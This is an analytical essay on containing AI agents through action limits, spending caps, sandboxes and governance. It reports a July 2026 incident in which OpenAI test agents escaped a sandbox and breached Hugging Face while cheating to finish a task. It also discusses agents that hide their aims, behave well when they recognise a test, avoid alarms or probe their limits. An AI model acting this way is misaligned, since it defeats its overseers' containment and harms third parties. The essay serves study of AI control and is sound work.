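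If this works as Terminal 3 describes, the agent's part in this sensitive task is not itself sensitive. The cap on the total wouldn't stop the agent from paying the wrong people, so keeping the bank details out of its reach is just as important. Confining agents to low-risk tasks takes less engineering and is harder to get wrong, but it rules out designs like this one.

OWASP's principle of *least agency* extends least privilege to autonomy. A developer should give an agent no more freedom to choose its own steps than the task requires, and shouldn't use an agent where a simpler program would do. IMDA and Reid and colleagues give similar advice. For the refund service, the principle might mean replacing the records agent with an ordinary database search, which can't follow an instruction hidden in an email. Sotiropoulos and colleagues credit OWASP's list to hundreds of contributors and link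 many of its entries to real incidents, including misuse of legitimate tools and leaked credentials.

None of this guidance is legally binding, although a customer could make parts of it binding through a contract. Some financial rules do bind companies that use agents. Nandakumara cites the UK's regime for senior managers and the Australian regulator APRA, and says both expect a named person to be accountable for what AI does. These rules don't cap the size of a loss, but they give the person accountable for it a reason to set a limit. Without that reason, the drawbacks of a limit are much easier to see than its benefits.

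### One organisation, several, or none in charge

A company can limit only the agents and systems it controls. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the rules the agents share. Under *singular governance*, one organisation controls every agent. Under *federated governance*, several organisations accept shared rules, as sellers do in an online marketplace. In *open environments*, agents meet on the internet, and no single authority governs them all.

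| Setting | Who can impose a shared budget? | Who can cut a link between agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | The organisation | The organisation |
| Federated governance | The participants by agreement, or the operator of the shared platform | Each organisation for its own agents, and the operator for any agent on the platform |
| Open environments | Nobody for the whole; each organisation for its own agents | Each organisation for its own agents only |

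The refund service appears to belong in the first row. The retailer can cap all of its refunds, stop the mail agent from writing to the records agent, or shut everything down. It also has to ensure that stopping one agent stops any others that agent has started. Reid and colleagues recommend passing on the shutdown signal, giving every agent an expiry time in case the signal fails, and capping how many can run at once.

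But a customer may use her own agent to write the email. The system then includes an agent that the retailer doesn't control and may not recognise. The retailer's budget still limits its refunds, because they all pass through its own payment software, but it doesn't limit what the other agent does elsewhere. If a fraudster's agent sends false claims to 200 retailers, each with a daily limit of $5,000, it could obtain up to $1 million in a day without exceeding any retailer's limit.

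Shared rules would let somebody set a limit across all 200. Voluntary restraint is unlikely to be enough, because an organisation that holds its agents back loses out to those that don't. Reid and colleagues describe GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents shared resources such as a fishery. With neutral instructions, the agents usually exhausted the resource quickly, even though a sustainable strategy was available. The report therefore recommends that the shared infrastructure ration use through quotas or prices, and slow or pause all the agents if total use passes a threshold. The threshold should be secret so that agents can't stay just below it.

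Shared rules can also give people time to reverse a mistake. In an invented case from the report, a buyer allows its agent to spend up to $20,000, realises that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit during the negotiations. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The buyer can't cancel the deal alone, because the seller is another company. A marketplace could require the agent to confirm its authority before closing, and give both sides a cooling-off period. These delays would also slow chain reactions, such as thousands of shopping agents switching to the same supplier after a small price cut.

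The participants won't always want a limit. If sellers' agents learn to keep prices high, the sellers profit and their customers pay more. Reid and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three sellers rose by roughly 36% after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms weren't language models and had no way to communicate with each other, so there was no communication to block. The operator of a marketplace could look for matching price rises and suspend the agents responsible, but no single seller has much reason to do so.

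In an open environment, no operator can disconnect two agents that belong to other people. An organisation can cap its own agents' actions and spending, refuse to deal with unknown agents, or restrict its agents to services it trusts. Reid and colleagues conclude that no operator could alone stop a fault spreading through a tool that thousands of organisations use, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it tried to halt everyone.

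Even a budget for each agent would be hard to apply, because one person can register many agents. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, roughly 88 each. A limit of $100 per agent would allow the average person $8,800, and someone who wanted more could register more agents. A limit per person would require a reliable way to connect each agent to its owner. Reid and colleagues note that the technical standards for this exist, but that no widely trusted body issues identities linking agents to their owners.

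Payment companies may be able to fill part of this gap. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop, its bank and the customer's bank see that an agent made a purchase. The customer's bank could use this to set a separate limit on the total spending of all the customer's agents, across all shops. The limit would cover only payments through that bank and would not restrict how many messages the agents send.

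## Do the limits hold for highly capable agents?

A bank's cap on what a customer's agents may spend protects the customer only if the agents can't get around it. An agent that struggles to read an invoice probably won't find a flaw in the bank's software, but a far more capable one might. The more capable agent might also do serious damage without breaking any limit, because it can achieve more with the same permissions.

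### Two parts of the remaining risk

Let *F* be the event that the limits fail, and *C* a catastrophe, meaning a loss far beyond what the agent's owner could accept. A catastrophe happens either after the limits have failed or while they still hold, so

$$P(C) \le \underbrace{P(F)}_{\text{the limits fail}} + \underbrace{P(C \text{ and not } F)}_{\text{catastrophe through permitted actions}}.$$

Suppose a company estimates a 0.1% yearly chance that its limits fail and a 0.5% yearly chance of a catastrophe through permitted actions. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is then at most 0.6%. If the company makes its enforcement ten times more reliable, this upper bound falls only to 0.51%, because most of the risk comes from actions that the limits allow.

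The inequality counts every failure of the limits as a catastrophe, which is pessimistic, since an agent that gets past a limit may do nothing harmful afterwards. But when a limit fails, the possible loss no longer has a known maximum. If an agent gets around the retailer's cap of $5,000 a day, the retailer could lose whatever is in the account. A second cap that the retailer's software can't change would limit this loss. If the retailer's bank refuses to pay out more than $20,000 a day, the retailer can lose at most $20,000 a day in refunds when its own cap fails.

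### How scale affects enforcement

A limit that is very unlikely to fail on any one attempt can still be likely to fail at least once when agents make many attempts. If each independent attempt to get past the limit succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 0.00001 and 100,000 attempts, this is about 63%.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success if *p* is 1 in 100,000 | If *p* is 1 in 10 million |
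|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% | 9.5% |

To keep the chance of any success near 1% over 100,000 attempts, the company needs the chance of success per attempt, *p*, to be about 1 in 10 million. By the rule of three, confirming this would take about 30 million attempts, all of them failures, by agents as capable as the ones in use.

The table counts attempts to get past a limit, not tasks. Most agents never make such an attempt, so a company might run its agents millions of times before it had 100,000 attempts. The attempts are unlikely to be independent, because copies of one model tend to try the same things. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the enforcement software contains a flaw that these copies can find. The chance of a failure stays at 1% however many attempts they make, but if the flaw exists, thousands of copies may find it in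 the same week.

Failed attempts can also help the company, provided somebody notices them. Suppose each attempt has a 0.001% chance of succeeding and a 1% chance of setting off an alarm first, and that staff stop every agent at the first alarm. The chance that an agent succeeds before any alarm is then

$$\frac{0.00001}{0.00001 + 0.01} \approx 0.1\%,$$

no matter how many attempts the agents would otherwise have made. This is a large improvement on 63%, but it requires staff to treat one blocked attempt as a reason to halt the whole system. A company that restarts its agents without finding out what happened loses most of the benefit. So does one whose agents have learned to avoid the alarm.

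### The incident of July 2026

The Straits Times' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* reports that OpenAI agents left their test environment in July 2026 and reached another company's systems. OpenAI had described that environment as "highly isolated". It was testing the agents' ability to attack computers, so it had more reason than most companies to expect them to try to get past the limits.

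The case for limiting actions depends on the limits being enforced, and the incident shows that a company can be wrong about this even with expert staff and a plan for isolation. Capital FM's *OpenAI says its AI went rogue and launched ‘unprecedented’ cyber-attack* quotes Gina Neff, who heads a technology centre at the University of Cambridge, as concluding that OpenAI hadn't made its sandbox secure enough. If she is right, a better sandbox might have held. But a company usually learns that its sandbox is too weak only after something has got out, so it can't set *P*(*F*) to zero just because it tried to build a secure one.

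The incident also gives reason to doubt the assumption that someone will stop a faulty agent in time. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that the activity at the other company, Hugging Face, ran from 11 to 13 July, and that OpenAI detected something suspicious on 19 July, six days after it ended. A limit on losses that depended on OpenAI intervening within hours would have been far too optimistic.

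The agents did not need hostile aims. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that the agent had not run amok: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." It had cheated to complete its task. Ordinary agents also have tasks and meet obstacles, so this part of the explanation applies to them.

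Other parts of the incident don't carry over to a refund agent. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Models Escaped and Hacked a Company in Cybersecurity Test Gone Wrong* reports that OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking commands for the test. A refund agent isn't assigned hacking tasks and usually keeps its trained refusals. OpenAI stressed that the test conditions did not reflect its normal production environment. It has an interest in saying so, but the differences are real. The incident is also a single case from an unknown number of tests, so it can't provide a failure rate for tests, let alone for customer service.

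Companies other than the leading laboratories also have reason to worry. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, told the BBC that the feat was well within the known capabilities of current high-powered models. Matt Suiche of Tolmo, a security company that works with agents, said his company had seen similar results without the latest models, though Tolmo benefits if people believe this. The incident is probably more relevant to a company that gives a capable agent a command line and a hard technical task than to one whose agent can only look up orders.

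### Harm through permitted output

Even perfectly enforced limits on an agent's actions don't prevent it from doing harm through its words. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that developers build advanced AI as a tool that answers questions and recommends actions, which people would then carry out. A useful system can hardly have a smaller action surface. The tool can't pay anyone or delete anything, so nearly all of the remaining risk comes from people acting on what it tells them.

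*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) lists three cases in which harm occurred because people acted on false AI output. Lawyers filed a court document that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. A professor insisted on failing students because ChatGPT had wrongly claimed to have written their papers. A woman lost €830,000 to fraudsters who used AI-generated photos and news articles to convince her that she was dating an actor. The AI had no authority to file the document, fail the students or transfer the woman's savings, but the people who believed its output did.

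The worst cost of a message is therefore the worst thing that its readers might do because of it. For a reader inside a company, this can have a limit. Suppose the refund service can pay out at most $5,000 a day and sends difficult cases to a clerk, who can approve at most $10,000 a day. If the clerk believes everything the agents write, the retailer can lose at most

$$\$5{,}000 + \$10{,}000 = \$15{,}000$$

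a day in refunds. The retailer gets this bound by limiting the clerk, since no limit on the agents' wording would provide it. It can't do the same for customers. If an agent gives 10,000 of them the same bad advice about a faulty heater, the retailer has no control over what they do next.

Code raises a similar problem because it runs with the permissions of the program it is added to. A coding agent in a sandbox without network access can't touch a company's payments. But if a programmer copies its code into the payment system, a rounding error that overpays five cents on each of two million daily transactions costs the company $100,000 a day, even though the sandbox worked as intended. Testing the code and restricting the program that runs it can reduce the damage, but neither is a limit on the agent.

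### How persuasive is AI?

How much this matters depends partly on how easily a capable agent can persuade people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with people in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

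Ordinary participants acting as persuaders raised agreement by 4.7 points more than the control chat did. The best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants raised it by 7.2 points, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. The AI systems raised it by about 13. Among people who had initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

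The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and stood to win up to £1,000, so lack of effort is unlikely to explain the gap. Hackenburg and colleagues also coached 43 debaters by letting them practise against the AI that had beaten them and showing them what it would have written in their place. The debaters' average rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and the AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

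The AI's lead over the coached debaters did disappear when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. In the first experiment, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. A company could impose a similar cap on an agent that deals with the public, which would make each conversation less persuasive. But the capped AI still matched some of the world's best debaters, one model can hold thousands of conversations at once, and the cap would not limit what a persuaded person does.

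Participants lost nothing by changing their opinions about policy, so these results may be weak evidence of how a clerk with a rule to follow and a job to lose would behave. The fourth experiment is closer to a harmful case because it involved real money. AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children. But giving to a well-known charity is very different from approving a suspicious payment. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that AI systems with the wrong aims could influence the people who audit them, but their experiments did not test this. Still, the results make it unwise to assume that a reviewer will win an argument with the agent she is reviewing. It would be safer to base the decision on records that the agent can't write.

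### Osogami's limit on autonomous action

Osogami, a researcher at IBM, proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. He wants to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or an irreversible global catastrophe. Regulators have often used the amount of computation used to train a model as a sign of danger. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Osogami argues that this measure fails to capture agents that gain much of their ability by reasoning for longer after training. Computation after training is also hard to measure, because agents can store results, share them and learn from them, so it isn't clear where one run ends and the next begins.

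Actions are easier to count. Osogami assumes that designers have already excluded any action that could cause a catastrophe by itself, such as launching a nuclear weapon. The remaining danger is long sequences of individually harmless actions. In the simplest version of his rule, an agent may take *T* actions in a row once there is enough evidence that every sequence of *T* − 1 actions has very low existential risk. After *T* actions, it must stop or consult a person.

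The reasoning is that a small change in a safe sequence should produce only a small change in danger. Let *g*(*z*) measure the danger of a sequence *z*, with zero or less counting as acceptable. Nobody knows *g*, but suppose it never changes by more than the distance *d* between two sequences. If a known sequence *z*₀ has a safety margin of *ε*, so that *g*(*z*₀) ≤ −*ε*, then any sequence within a distance of *ε* satisfies

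$$g(z) \le g(z_0) + d(z, z_0) \le -\varepsilon + \varepsilon = 0.$$

If *d* is the difference in length and *ε* is 1, a good record with 1,000 actions justifies 1,001.

Developers would give a regulator a list of the permitted actions, the proposed limit and the evidence from shorter sequences. Osogami suggests counting only actions with outside effects, such as calls to other services, and setting different limits for different kinds of agent. An agent that controls machinery might get a lower limit than one that writes reports.

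#### Where should the threshold be?

The mathematics requires danger to grow gradually as sequences of actions get longer, but sometimes it grows suddenly. For example, deleting a live database and then its backup destroys data that would have survived either deletion alone, so a good record of single deletions can be misleading about the risk of combining them.

Osogami's stricter definition of a safe sequence excludes this case. A sequence has very low risk only if it also leaves the world in a state where any permitted next action is safe. Deleting the database fails that test because deleting the backup could come next. But the definition requires somebody to judge the state of the world after every sequence, and Osogami proposed counting actions because nobody can observe that state well enough. Under this definition, evidence about *T* − 1 actions is also sufficient only if it already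 shows that the *T*th will be safe.

Evidence about rare catastrophes is hard to collect. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate of one catastrophe in a million runs would take about three million runs without a catastrophe. Osogami acknowledges that testing for existential risk in the real world could cause the harm, and that an agent may behave well because it recognises a test. Both problems make it harder to obtain a reliable safety record, which his rule requires.

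Choosing the step size is another difficulty. If raising the limit by one action required a week of evidence, going from 1,000 to 2,000 would take 19 years. Steps of 100 actions would take ten weeks in total, but each would require a safety margin 100 times as large. Osogami says he intends to slow the growth of autonomy, which answers the complaint about delay but doesn't determine the right step size. He criticises the thresholds for training computation as arbitrary, and a threshold of 1,000 actions would be open to the same criticism.

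Developers would also define what counts as one action. Osogami expects them to choose definitions that let their agents do useful work. That gives them a reason to count "process today's refunds" as one action, although it might involve 50 payments. A regulator could require them to count each payment separately, but would need to set a similar rule for every tool. And if a person's approval resets the count, a reviewer who approves without checking lets an agent with a limit of 1,000 actions continue indefinitely.

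#### What if several agents share the sequence?

Ten agents that may each take 1,000 actions can together take 10,000. Osogami therefore proposes counting the actions of cooperating agents together, in a graph that shows how each agent's work feeds into the others'. An orchestrator could keep the count for the agents it controls, much as payment software keeps a shared budget. Agents without an orchestrator would have to report their actions to each other. Osogami concedes he has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance.

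The boundaries of the graph are hard to draw even within one company. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, saves its notes and stops, and another agent reads the notes the next morning and continues. If the second agent gets a new allowance, the limit is easy to avoid. Otherwise, any two agents that use the same documents may belong to one sequence, and the whole company could reach its limit within hours. A workable rule would need to define when work is finished, which can't be determined from the number of actions.

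Enforcement is also weaker than it needs to be. Osogami suggests that the agent could track its own actions and shut down at the limit, perhaps because its training rewards it for doing so. This self-monitoring is least suitable for a highly capable agent, and software outside the model could count tool calls more reliably. Osogami would add legal penalties for developers who don't comply, though he accepts that malicious ones might find loopholes.

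With an external counter, the limit could still be worth having alongside caps on the actions themselves. It would give people regular chances to notice an agent going wrong, and it would stop an abandoned agent from running for months. Neither benefit requires knowing the exact length at which sequences become dangerous.

### Can developers separate useful abilities from dangerous ones?

An agent that can find security flaws in a company's software may also be able to find them in its own sandbox, but without that ability there would be no reason to use the agent. Hyland and colleagues, who propose building systems from deliberately limited agents, acknowledge that planning, persuasion and technical knowledge can all support misuse as well as useful work.

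Hyland and colleagues respond by separating the other things that harm requires. An agent with dangerous knowledge doesn't have to have the authority to use it, and the agent that writes a plan doesn't have to be the one that carries it out. The security agent could examine a copy of the software, with no network access, and send its findings to a person who decides what to change. This reduces the number of harmful things the agent can do alone. But the findings could still be harmful, and the approach relies on the sandbox containing an agent chosen for its skill at finding flaws. For such work, they recommend adding monitoring, outside verification and human oversight.

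A more ambitious reply is to limit the abilities themselves. Supporters of "bounded AI" want systems that are strong enough in one field to be very useful but too weak in others to escape control. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, is an encouraging example. It has helped biologists a great deal, and it cannot persuade people to help it escape. A system for designing drugs likewise needs little knowledge of politics or skill at persuasion.

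It is uncertain whether developers can leave selected abilities out of systems built for more general tasks. Current models have uneven abilities, and some have answered expert-level science questions while playing noughts and crosses badly. But developers did not choose those gaps, and later models may not have them. People who do well in one subject tend to do well in others, although a specific disorder such as dyslexia can leave general intelligence intact. If AI abilities also depend on a common core, a system good enough to run a long research project may pick up many of the abilities its designers wanted to leave out.

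The bounded approach also requires designers to understand a field well enough to say which results would be unacceptable. They can do this for refunds and much of protein research, but it is much harder for open-ended scientific research or strategic planning, which Hyland and colleagues cite as tasks that may need a general agent. They would allow one in such cases rather than give every agent broad abilities by default. The limited agents could learn to recognise tasks beyond their competence, which would help the system send each task to a suitable agent. This arrangement is sensible, but it leaves the most capable agents doing the work for which limits are hardest to write.

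### Competitors with fewer limits

A company can limit its own agents and still be harmed by someone else's. Hugging Face had no say in the limits on OpenAI's agents. Suppose 20 companies run highly capable agents. Nineteen of them each have a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and the last, which sets few limits, has a 1% chance. The total risk is about 1.2% a year. If the 19 careful companies eliminated their share, it would fall only to 1%.

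Competition makes such a company more likely to exist, because limits take time and block some useful work. Lawrence described OpenAI as under intense pressure from its rival Anthropic. Governments face a similar problem. The US administration has said it doesn't want to burden innovation with rules or lose ground to China in AI, according to Hindustan Times. If one country alone imposed strict limits, the work might move elsewhere.

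One reply is that if limited systems delivered most of the benefits at much lower risk, customers might choose them, and companies and governments might see less reason to build unlimited ones. Hyland and colleagues add that narrow systems may be cheaper to run and may face lighter duties under laws such as the EU's AI Act, whose heaviest obligations fall on general-purpose models. Sceptics answer that a world willing to give up more powerful AI for safety would already be developing it more cautiously. They also expect the technology to spread until many groups can build dangerous systems, so persuading the leading laboratories would not be enough.

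The sceptics' answer is stronger against voluntary restraint than against limits in general. Companies give up less when their competitors have to follow the same rules, and a payment network or cloud provider can apply a rule to all its customers at once. After the July incident, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called for mandatory independent testing, mandatory disclosure of security incidents and international cooperation. These measures would make it easier to find out who has weak limits, but they would do little about a group that hides its systems or works in a country outside the agreement, and one such group may be enough to cause the harm that the limits are meant to prevent.

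### Do limits replace alignment?

An *aligned* agent has aims that match what people intend. Three views are common: that limits can replace alignment, that they supplement it, and that they only delay the need for it.

Limits come closest to replacing alignment when an agent is too weak to defeat them and the worst permitted result is tolerable. If the retailer can afford to lose $5,000 a day, it doesn't need to know the refund agent's goals. Supporters of bounded AI hope to extend this to far more useful systems by keeping them below the level of capability at which people would need to guarantee that the systems always accept correction. This is reasonable while developers stay below that level, but it offers no way to make a system above it safe.

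For a highly capable agent, both parts of the remaining risk depend on its aims, which affect how often it tries to get past its limits and how it uses the actions it is allowed. Suppose a company runs its agents ten million times and 1% of the runs include an attempt on the limits. If each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, those 100,000 attempts produce the 63% chance of failure in the table. If better training reduces the share of runs with an attempt to 0.01%, there are only 1,000 attempts, and the chance of failure falls to 1% with the same enforcement software.

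This supports the view that limits and alignment supplement each other. Limits reduce the damage when training has gone wrong, and aligned agents are less likely to try to get around them. In the July test, OpenAI had deliberately weakened the models' refusals, so more depended on the sandbox. Woodward's description also shows why alignment has to mean more than obedience, since the agent pursued its assigned task in a way that the people who set it had not intended.

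The two protections can still fail together. An agent that hides its aims during testing may persuade its developers both that its training has succeeded and that looser limits are safe. A company should therefore be reluctant to relax one protection because the other seems to work, for instance by widening permissions because an agent has behaved well so far.

Some people think limits only buy time because they expect agents to improve faster than the software that contains them. Suppose the chance that an attempt to get past the limits succeeds starts at one in a billion and rises tenfold with each generation of models. With 100,000 attempts per generation, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.01% for the first generation, 0.1% for the second, 1% for the third, 9.5% for the fourth and 63% for the fifth. A company that judged its limits by their record over the first three generations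 would have little warning of this increase.

Nobody knows whether the chance of success will rise like this, because defenders can improve too. After the July incident, Hugging Face said that protecting an online platform now means using AI for defence to keep pace. Travis Lelle, an engineer at the security company Guidepoint, said defenders are at a disadvantage because attacking agents have no restrictions, while the best defensive tools are behind safeguards that can't take context into account. But defenders choose the permissions, and they can reduce them when they doubt that the software will contain an agent, since a flaw in a sandbox matters less if the agent can't reach anything valuable.

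Osogami presents his limit as a baseline for further research, not a full solution to existential risk. If limits only delay the need for alignment, their value depends on what researchers achieve in the meantime. Limited agents could help with the parts of alignment research that people can check, such as running experiments or verifying proofs. They are poorly suited to taking over all of it, because nobody yet understands alignment well enough to say which mistakes would be tolerable.
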